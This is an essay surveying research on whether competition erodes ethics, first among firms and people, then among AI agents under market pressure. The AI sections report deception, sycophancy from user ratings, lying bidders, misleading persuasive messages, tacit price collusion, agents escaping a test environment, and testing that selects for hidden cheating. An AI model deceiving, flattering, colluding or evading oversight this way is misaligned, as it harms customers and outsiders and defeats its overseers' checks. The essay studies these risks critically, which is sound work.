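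The same two economists and a colleague estimated the size of the effect in an earlier paper, *Does Competition Encourage Unethical Behavior?* (Cai, Liu and Xiao). They used data on more than 20,000 large and medium-sized firms from 1995 to 2002. A firm in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than average reported up to 18% less profit than an identical firm in an industry of average competitiveness.

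In their model, firms cheat for a different reason from Shleifer's factory owner. A firm invests whatever it keeps from the tax authorities, and the stronger the competition, the more it loses by investing less than its rivals. Even an owner who was growing richer might therefore hide profits to keep up. The estimate assumes that differences between the two ways of measuring profit are unrelated to competition, although Cai and colleagues tested this in several ways. Some of the hiding was legal use of loopholes, so the 18% is not a measure of fraud.

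### Mice, markets and money

Researchers can't randomly assign firms to competitive markets in field studies, but they can randomly assign people to markets in laboratory experiments. In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had participants choose between money and a mouse's life. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and looked after any that participants spared. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. In a two-person market, a seller in charge of a mouse negotiated with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In this market, 72% of sellers accepted the money.

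Falk and Szech also tried a market with more traders. Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) quotes their finding that the price of a mouse's life fell sharply there. But the price can fall without anyone becoming less scrupulous, because it depends on the least scrupulous sellers. Suppose ten people would sell for at least €2, €4 and so on up to €20, and there are only three buyers. The three sales will take place at about €6 to €8, although the ten people's minimum prices average €11. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that the experiment's results support the opposite of Falk and Szech's conclusion.

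The two-person market had a more serious problem. People who decided alone chose once, while traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech judged each trader by the lowest price he would accept in any round. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time has about a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, whether or not he is in a market.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 francs, but if they did, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Two people bargained over how to split the money in the market, while one person decided for both outside it. The table gives the 2020 working paper's figures for the proportion of people willing to take 10 francs or less.

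| | No market | Two-person market |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41% | 42% |
| Ten rounds | 69% | 75% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left figure with the bottom right one. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no statistically significant difference. Repetition did make a difference, and not only because it gave people more chances to give in. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median choice instead of their lowest, the figure for ten rounds was still 57%, both in the market and outside it. They suggest that people may feel a good deed in one round permits a selfish choice in another. It may also have mattered that only one of the ten rounds, picked at random, had real consequences.

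These two-person markets do not test Shleifer's argument, because neither trader has a rival who can undercut him. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs with a total of 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than someone else. In another, some people competed for a £10 prize at a simple task, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

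On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 of a standard deviation, with an uncertainty range of 0.027 to 0.144. A typical person in the competitive version therefore behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the group without competition. Results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. The true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs, twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

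Huber and colleagues looked for features that might explain why the designs' results disagreed, such as whether a design measured cheating or generosity, whether there was a cash prize, and whether behaving badly helped people to win. Together these features explained at most 6.4% of the disagreement, although 45 designs may be too few to reveal a pattern. The participants were strangers playing online for small sums, and none would lose their livelihood by being honest. The small average effect is therefore weak evidence of how a garage would behave if it needed customers to survive its first year.

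### Fairer strangers and friendlier firms

Some evidence from outside the laboratory favours markets. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had people in small-scale societies around the world play games like this. They reported in 2010 that people whose communities relied more on markets tended to treat others more fairly, as the eighteenth-century admirers of commerce whom Hirschman surveyed would have expected. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reviews this and similar research. In one comparison, the most trusting and generous community was a rural American one, the only one from a fully market-oriented society. Another study found only weak support for the link.

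These are correlations, so fair-minded communities may attract more trade. People can also rely on markets in which sellers face little competition. A village that buys all its food from a single shop depends heavily on the market, but its shopkeeper has no rivals. The research suggests that trading with strangers goes with treating them fairly, but it can't show how competition affects that fairness.

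Competition between firms might make people kinder to their colleagues. Suppose two firms, Hale and Shaw, have 100 workers each. At Hale 80 of them help their colleagues, and at Shaw 20 do. Helping takes time, so in both firms the helpers win fewer promotions and some stop helping. After five years, the share of helpers has fallen from 80% to 76% at Hale and from 20% to 16% at Shaw. But Hale's workers get more done together, so Hale has grown to 150 people while Shaw still has 100. The two firms now have 130 helpers among 250 workers, or 52%, up from 50%.

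This is selection between groups. Helping became rarer inside each firm but more common overall, because the firm with more helpers grew faster. In the Price equation, the covariance between helping and growth outweighed the change within firms. The process can continue only if something keeps the firms different, such as new workers adopting their colleagues' habits or firms hiring people like those they already have. If workers change jobs often and bring their habits with them, the difference between Hale and Shaw will disappear, leaving only the decline within firms.

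Researchers call this cultural group selection when shared customs hold the groups together. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele looked for it among workers in *The Origins of Human Prosociality* (2018). They found that people in firms facing more competition trusted others more, and that people who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting. They took this as a sign that competition favours firms with cooperative norms, which their workers then pick up. However, trusting people is different from being willing to sacrifice for them, and workers may also cooperate simply because their jobs are at risk.

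An experiment shows that this second explanation can be enough on its own. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* used a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or put it into a shared pot that benefits the whole group. When groups competed with each other, their members contributed far more and earned more on average. The experimenters formed new groups every round, so no group lasted long enough for selection to favour it, but competition between groups still made it worthwhile for individuals to cooperate.

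Selection between groups also needs groups of the right size. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports large differences in altruism between suburbs, so cultural group selection probably does not work on whole cities. People who are good to their colleagues may also treat outsiders badly. For example, the mechanics at a New York garage might help each other generously while they pass dirty cars together.

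### Who wants the cheating, who sees it and who pays

In Bennett and colleagues' data, garages cheated for the customers they were most likely to lose. Owners of luxury cars are less likely than other drivers to switch to another garage nearby, perhaps because their time is more valuable, and competition had almost no effect on whether their cars passed the test.

Better tests made cheating harder. After a mechanic erases the fault codes, several indicators in the car's computer stay unset until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to have two unset indicators, but newer cars only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. That may be partly because newer cars fail less often, which gave garages less reason to cheat on them, but pass rates dropped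 sharply at exactly the model year when the stricter rule began. A small change in what the test could detect seems to have removed most of the effect of competition without reducing the number of rivals.

The driver of a polluting car saves the cost of a repair, while other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar pattern in credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. When a third agency entered the market, ratings rose, which pleased the issuers but gave investors less accurate information. In China, the public treasury lost tax revenue when firms hid profits, and the firms' customers had no reason to object.

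Competition gives firms a stronger reason to please customers who can go elsewhere. It tends to make conduct worse when someone else bears the harm and customers either benefit from the misconduct or can't detect it. It should make conduct better when the harm falls on customers who can see it and leave. This is an inference from a few industries, and Huber and colleagues' experiments neither confirm nor refute it, because most had no customers.

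Even when cheating is profitable, more competition doesn't necessarily produce more of it. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) modelled suppliers who care about consequences and might excuse misconduct by saying that someone else would do it anyway. They found that intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of such suppliers when they are profitable. One possible reason is that competition also lowers profit margins, so a firm gains less from each customer it wins by cheating. New York's garages, by contrast, could not compete on the price of a test, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer. Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small firms can also avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

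Dewatripont and Tirole warn that competition may still lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. For example, a shoe cooperative that already spends all its spare money on adult wages has none left to match its rivals' price cuts.

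## Are AI systems evolving under market pressure, or being bred?

A company can replace all its AI agents in an afternoon and copy the best one as often as it likes, but it can't do that with its employees. Competition might therefore change AI systems much faster than it changes firms or people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would probably change AI systems for the worse. He reasoned that competition among companies and armed forces will determine which AIs people copy and which they drop, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish traits. He concluded that the most influential AIs are likely to be selfish.

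The first premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions for selection. AIs differ, because users adapt them to different jobs; new versions resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, training data and designs; and some versions win more users than others. None of this requires an AI to copy itself. Hendrycks also expects competition to weaken supervision. If a company's AI has produced good advertisements for a year, the company may stop checking them, and a rival that still checks everything will be slower.

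For the second premise, he imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling a similar agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when nobody will notice, so it should earn more. Other traits could spread for similar reasons. A business is less likely to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily do without. An AI that only seems useful may attract as many customers as one that is useful. These traits could spread quickly, because several generations of AIs could pass in minutes.

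Hendrycks doubts that the forces that make animals and people cooperate would protect humans from AIs. Returning favours makes sense only while each side has something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Evolution also favours helping relatives, but AIs would be more closely related to each other than to us. Groups of AIs would do better without human members who slowed them down. Clever AIs might reason their way to morality, but that would protect people only if moral truths exist, are good for humans, and guide what AIs do.

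Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually broadly, for any behaviour that helps an AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that takes over a bookkeeper's job would often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that are harder to understand. An honest, law-abiding AI could be selfish in this sense, so even if he is right that selfish AIs will win, they need not be ruthless.

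His historical examples don't all support him either. He argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could read the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody fully understands how today's systems reach their answers. But he also describes how people abandoned Internet Explorer, despite Microsoft's backing, because it was slow, unstable and insecure. Users notice when a browser crashes, while few notice or mind that engineers can't follow a program's reasoning.

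### Putting the customers into a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many formal models that Hendrycks could have adapted. Cowen asked for a model that assumes, among other things, that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He accepted that some people might want ruthless AIs, but said that he does not look for ruthless employees or research assistants himself.

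As a rough model, suppose two bookkeeping agents start with equal numbers of users and gain new ones through recommendations. The honest agent gains 20% more users each round. The ruthless one saves its users more money and attracts 30% more, but some users find that it has cheated them and leave. If 20% leave each round, it grows by only 10%, and after ten rounds it has 30% of the market. If it cheats only outsiders and no users leave, it has 69% after ten rounds.

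If each round takes a week instead of a year, the outcome arrives about fifty times sooner, whether the ruthless agent takes over because users tolerate it or loses because they don't. Hendrycks is right that AIs could evolve very quickly, but we can't infer from this whether they would become more ruthless.

Cowen's second assumption was that people could use contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results, as a sales commission does. He thought such contracts might get AIs to do exactly what their users want, or at least a fair amount of it, and that people would stop investing in AIs that did no work. This assumes that an AI wants something its user can give or withhold. Such contracts also don't protect outsiders, because a commission can encourage an agent to cheat them.

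### Wolves and spaniels

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In his first premise, it covers any process in which some variants spread more than others, including deliberate breeding. In his second, it has to mean blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners, because that is the kind that usually produces selfish animals. Blind selection produced lions that kill other males' cubs, while dog breeding, which also meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, produced gentle animals such as spaniels.

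The philosophers Boudry and Friederich borrow from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, small variations arise without foresight, and each individual inherits its traits from one or two parents. Small changes usually have small effects on success, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. AI development differs in several ways. Engineers make changes on purpose, some of them very large. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so their systems have no clear line of descent. People also choose which systems to release, which Boudry and Friederich consider the most important difference.

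Borrowing between developers would not alone prevent selection for ruthlessness. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated neighbours, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. If developers copied a profitable way of cheating from each other, it too could spread faster than by inheritance alone. The objection to Hendrycks therefore depends mainly on who chooses and what they want.

Boudry and Friederich count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. People usually kill dogs that attack them, or at least stop them from breeding, so meekness spreads. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out AIs that show signs of deceit or a hunger for power in the same way. But they stress that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

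They also deny that competition always makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, as has nuclear power. Passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt the airline. But airline passengers know when they buy a ticket that they could die in a crash. An AI that cheats its user's suppliers is more like a New York garage that passes dirty cars in emissions tests, because the customer gains and someone else is harmed. In such cases, only regulation or the threat of a lawsuit is likely to put the kind of pressure on companies that passengers put on airlines.

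Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well. But they argue that neither problem makes selection blind, since for most of history people bred plants and animals without knowing anything about genes.

### The update that flattered its users

An OpenAI update in 2025 shows how well customers do as breeders of AI systems. Released on 25 April, it made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Users complained and posted absurd examples online, and three days after the release OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

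OpenAI explained afterwards that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Together with other changes, this had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. The small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

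User ratings therefore helped produce the flattery that user complaints later helped remove. Someone rating a single answer may enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant, but be alarmed when he sees the model praise everybody's plans. Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that AIs rewarded for answers that seem right to people may learn to say what people want to hear. But the withdrawal also supports Boudry and Friederich's argument, because the developer could still remove a trait it had bred by mistake.

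Customers also disagreed about what they wanted. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model that the company restored it for paying users. The restored model was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people preferred it for various reasons, including its warmth. A company that gave all its customers what they asked for might well keep selling some flattering models.

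Flattery is also unusually easy to catch, because the user sees it. If an agent lied to a supplier to get its user a discount, the user would probably give it a thumbs-up, and the supplier would have no way to rate it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher revived the evolutionary warning in the journal PNAS. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves and the environment determines which persist.

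Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is a small example of an ecosystem. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such simulations produce parasites, parasites that live on other parasites, and deception, although nobody selects for them. Müller and his co-authors think some current research is moving in this direction, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because an agent's chance of producing successors depends largely on how well it does in coding tests that people chose.

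The biologists also think that breeding itself is riskier with AIs than with animals. Cattle breeders wanted more milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. AI developers want more intelligence, which is what lets people control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that selection for intelligence will make AIs better at deceiving people and escaping control.

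Boudry answers that people have been breeding cleverer chess programs for decades without finding them harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess. An agent that can write software, spend money and understand its instructions has abilities that would help it evade its supervisors if it ever tried. Boudry would say it has no reason to try, since blind selection has never given it a drive to survive or dominate. So the chess example is better evidence about motives than about abilities.

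People also disagree about how many breeders there are. Anyone can download and modify some AI models, so a developer may select for docility while later users select for something else. Müller and his co-authors, quoted by Boudry, think this looks more like ecology than farming. They expect online platforms to select for whatever holds people's attention, attackers to select for skill at attacking, and markets to sometimes reward an early launch over safety.

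Boudry compares AI development to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He argues that breeders who want different things are less likely to produce a single type of AI, such as a selfish one. But buyers who differ about almost everything else may still all want cheap agents that get results. If cheating outsiders helped with that, it could spread among bookkeeping, sales and purchasing agents alike. Boudry accepts that human breeders can cause harm, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive, but he attributes such harm to human aims such as profit rather than to blind evolution. That distinction matters for whether AIs will acquire drives of their own, though it makes little difference to a supplier whom an AI has cheated.

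### What breeders can't see

PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of Boudry's criticisms, together with an answer from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), whose paper he had criticised. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding can go wrong even if people stay in control, because they will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a disastrous fault that appears only rarely.

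Suppose an agent makes a ruinous mistake once in every 10,000 jobs. If its developer tests it on 1,000 jobs, there is about a 90% chance that the mistake won't appear. The developer would need to test about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If customers then used the agent for a million jobs a day, it would make about 100 such mistakes daily. And if it were slightly cheaper than its rivals because it skipped a safety check, buyers would prefer it until the losses came to light.

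Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), grants that people will probably be able to judge AIs only from the outside, and that this is risky, but he says animal breeders were always in the same position. His paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. But a bad variety spreads from field to field over several seasons, while a company can install a faulty AI agent in a million places on the same day.

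Testing can also select for concealment. Suppose that, of 100 versions of an agent, ten cheat during tests and five cheat only in situations that the tests don't cover. Discarding the first ten cuts the number of cheats from 15 to five, but the tests can't detect any of those five. If the developer builds the next generation from the remaining 90, the same tests will give no protection against this kind of cheating.

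Boudry and Friederich considered AIs that deliberately hide their motives, and objected that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. This is a fair objection to the claim that competition creates selfish motives, but none of the five hidden cheats needs a motive. They could have picked up their habits by accident in training and survived because nobody noticed them.

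In his later essay, Boudry goes further, saying that deceiving people makes no difference to the future spread of an AI system already in use. The GPT-4o episode suggests otherwise. When a developer trains on users' ratings, answers that please people by misleading them can shape the next version. The model needn't want to survive for this to happen. Boudry also cites Will Rinehart's claim that developers are competing to make their models better behaved, since newer models score higher on tests of alignment, which is how well an AI's conduct matches what people intend. That is some evidence that breeding works, but the scores, like users' ratings, are based on outward behaviour.

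### If AIs copied themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, for all the reasons he gives, that AIs could pose a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. But if each AI planned separately, none would control the whole population, just as businesses plan and still end up in price wars that none of them wanted.

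Müller and his co-authors report that current AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in some cases without permission. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could make an ecosystem possible. A reader of Boudry's later essay raised a related case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape shows that a developer can lose control of AIs it has bred, but it isn't evidence of evolution in the wild, because nothing suggests that the agents had descendants that inherited whatever helped them escape.

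Once self-copying AIs were loose, trying to destroy them could make them harder to destroy. Suppose defenders delete 99% of a million copies, and the remaining 10,000 survive because they are better at hiding. If those multiply, the next million will all be good at hiding. Pests and bacteria have become resistant to pesticides and antibiotics in the same way. Boudry thinks AIs probably will get loose at some point, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs helping the defenders. Although he disagrees with the biologists about this, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-copying agents.

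Some systems may not fit neatly into either scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can create copies or instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, what produces variants, what selects among them, and how much access the system has to the outside world. They count market performance as one possible selection pressure.

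Suppose a retailer's software copies whichever AI sales agent earned the most last week and deletes the rest. People wrote the rule, so by Boudry's standard they are still the breeders. But if nobody checks how the agents earn money, one that lies to customers will be copied as readily as one that finds them a better product, at least until returns reduce its earnings.

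## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

Researchers have begun to test claims about AI evolution by putting AI agents into small artificial markets. Most of the agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and each is given written instructions called a system prompt. The agents' behaviour can change through selection, in which the researchers remove some agents and copy others. It can also change when the model is retrained or when someone, sometimes the agent itself, rewrites the instructions.

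### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a population of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent answered the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also wrote the altered copies and could change the prompts in any way.

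The researchers ran two versions of this market, ten times each, for 25 rounds. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the second, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The agents began by getting about 37% of answers right and writing about 310 tokens per answer. In the first market, an agent like that loses an average of 215 units a round and goes bankrupt after about five rounds. It needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. By the last round, average accuracy had risen to 94%. In the second market, the same agent loses about 210 units a round because it writes too much. The average answer in that market shrank to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10%. Prompts that survived included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

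Nobody told the agents how the market worked, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. So they could not have planned any of this, and like Alchian's travellers, they succeeded or failed without knowing why.

Accuracy might also have risen because Claude tends to make prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them, whatever the market rewards. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of others, also picked at random. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting itself made the agents more accurate. In the Price equation, such a change belongs in the second part and does not count as selection.

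The neutral version therefore gives a better baseline than the agents' starting accuracy. Accuracy in that version was 67%. Relative to this, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points where mistakes were expensive and lowered it by 57 points where only tokens were expensive. The family trees also show how strong selection was in the token market. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral version.

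### Traits that change together

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though agents neither gained nor lost anything by being accurate. This happened because models do arithmetic better when they write out their working, which takes tokens. Biologists would call accuracy and token use correlated traits, meaning that they share a cause, so selection for one also changes the other. Among the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens used was 0.82.

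Suppose half the agents write out their working, use 400 tokens and are right 90% of the time, while the other half answer immediately, use 80 tokens and are right 10% of the time. Average accuracy starts at 50%. In the token market, the careful agents lose 300 units a round and go bankrupt after four rounds, while the quick ones gain 20 units a round. Once copies of the quick agents have replaced the careful ones, accuracy falls to 10%.

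Ruthlessness could spread in the same way. Suppose a shop keeps the customer-service agents that finish their calls fastest. If arranging a refund takes ten minutes and refusing one takes two, the shop will end up with agents that refuse refunds, although it only wanted shorter calls. Good traits could also spread this way. If the agents that kept the most accurate accounts also tended to be honest with suppliers, a company that selected for accurate accounts would get more honest agents.

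Nobody knows which traits go together in AI models, and some of the links are surprising. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research by Jan Betley and others, who found that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in ways unrelated to code. A developer who selects for one harmless-looking trait may therefore get others that nobody thought to test for.

The experiment shows that selection can change AI agents quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether markets favour ruthless ones. The agents never dealt with each other, and they could cheat only a buyer who paid for every answer without checking it. A buyer who checked even a few answers would soon have gone elsewhere. Pilgrim and colleagues nevertheless compare the token market's results to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicted. They also used only one model and chose a task in which they already expected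 longer answers to be more accurate.

### Training on an audience's approval

Developers can also change an agent by retraining the model it runs on. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for an electronic product, a statement for a political candidate, or a social media post about a news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the preferred version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the original facts.

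The table gives results for the second method. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests against it.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
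| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts. They became more popular, but the share with false information nearly tripled, even though Qwen was instructed to be truthful. In one example, the stated death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, rose from at least 78 to 80.

The sales results are much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the first method, Llama won 56.3% of contests and its misleading pitches increased by 5.7%. With the second, it won 55.9% and its misleading pitches increased by 14%, or about three more per thousand pitches. That 14% increase could easily be noise, because when GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three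 times, it found between 1.8% and 2.5% of them misleading.

Success and misleading claims did not always increase together, either. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold any better, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, income and education but no life story. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but false claims in election messages did not.

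Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But they saw only the descriptions. One of the trained models' pitches claimed that a watch case was silicone, which the product information did not mention. A customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims in ways their simulated audience could not.

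The study also doesn't show that competition caused the harm. It compares trained models with untrained ones, but includes no model trained to please an audience without a rival. OpenAI's flattering update came partly from users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers, so rewarding approval may be enough to cause harm.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change without retraining if it learns from its own failures. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing company needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs ten days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only the bidders' statements. Another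 copy of GPT-4o compares those statements with the facts and counts the lies.

Ying and colleagues tested bidders running on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a session, each bidder worked out why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions. The researchers report that the bidders drifted towards deception, but their rates of lying were already so high that they could not rise much. Even without permission to deceive, every model lied in at least 84% of sessions before the revision. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 90% to 98%.

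The models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. Each model's win rate at least quadrupled, while the number of lies it told per session rose by only 3% to 16%. The bidders may have learned to tell more useful lies or just to write better bids. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rival strategy can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. But each agent in their experiment revised its instructions only once, and none died out or was copied. The experiment therefore shows that agents can adapt, but it did not test how selection would change a population of them.

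The researchers also told bidders to revise their instructions honestly, because being caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. Across three models and ten scenarios, the share of messages containing a lie fell to around 40%, compared with as much as 82% when the models revised freely, and Gemini won every contract. But Gemini and Kimi, a Chinese model, told more than five lies per session, compared with fewer than four under free revision. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that honest bidders need more rhetoric to win, although they define the figure as a count of false claims.

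The bidders' original instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves, which may be why the honesty guidance only partly worked. Ying and colleagues did not try the guidance on bidders without that permission. Strategies developed under the guidance also transferred less well to new scenarios. Qwen won 67% of new contracts with its supposedly honest strategy and 100% with one it had developed after being encouraged to deceive. But 67% is still far more than the 11% to 22% that models won with no revision.

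Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. When each bidder sends only one message, the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of messages with a lie, but for Qwen the paper reports 88% of sessions and 52% of messages.

The setting also favours liars, because the simulation ends when the client picks a winner. A real client who hired the junior developer would find out on day 15 that the website wasn't ready. The client could then refuse to pay, and other clients might hear about it. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may not capture the effects of reputation over time.

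### Cooperation that harms customers

Competing agents sometimes become more cooperative. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents repeatedly play a game in which one player can give something up to benefit another. After each of ten generations, they kept the half that had earned the most, and these survivors advised new agents, which then devised their own strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues report that agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and earned more, those on GPT-4o became less generous, and those on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable change. All three models are now old, but the differences between them are still a reason not to generalise from experiments with a single model.

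The agents knew the rules and could plan, so the experiment combined selection with the agents' own reasoning. It also had no neutral version for comparison, so Claude's descendants may have become more generous because Claude tends to write generous strategies, rather than because generous agents survived more often.

When the agents are sellers, cooperation may be bad for everyone else. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products over 30 rounds. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs or profits, and they couldn't communicate. They still charged more than they would have if each had done the best it could against the other. Economists call this tacit collusion, because prices stay high without any agreement.

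Tian then had another AI study both sellers' records and write advice for them to share. After three rounds, their prices were steadier, and each seller's profit was closer to what it would have earned if one owner had controlled both products. The advice was to keep a steady gap between their prices and avoid matching them exactly. An earlier draft recommended raising prices whenever the rival did. The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets.

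The advice made the collusion more stable but did not significantly increase the sellers' total profit. The sellers did not discover the advice themselves. It came from an AI that was trying to raise their combined profit, much like a consultant advising both Ames and Birch on how to avoid a price war. No seller went bankrupt or left copies, so the experiment shows deliberate redesign rather than selection.

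Like the altruistic firms in the duopoly model, these sellers helped each other at their customers' expense. An experimenter who measured only how well AI agents cooperate might rate them highly, because the customers who overpaid were not among the players.

### Simulated vending machines

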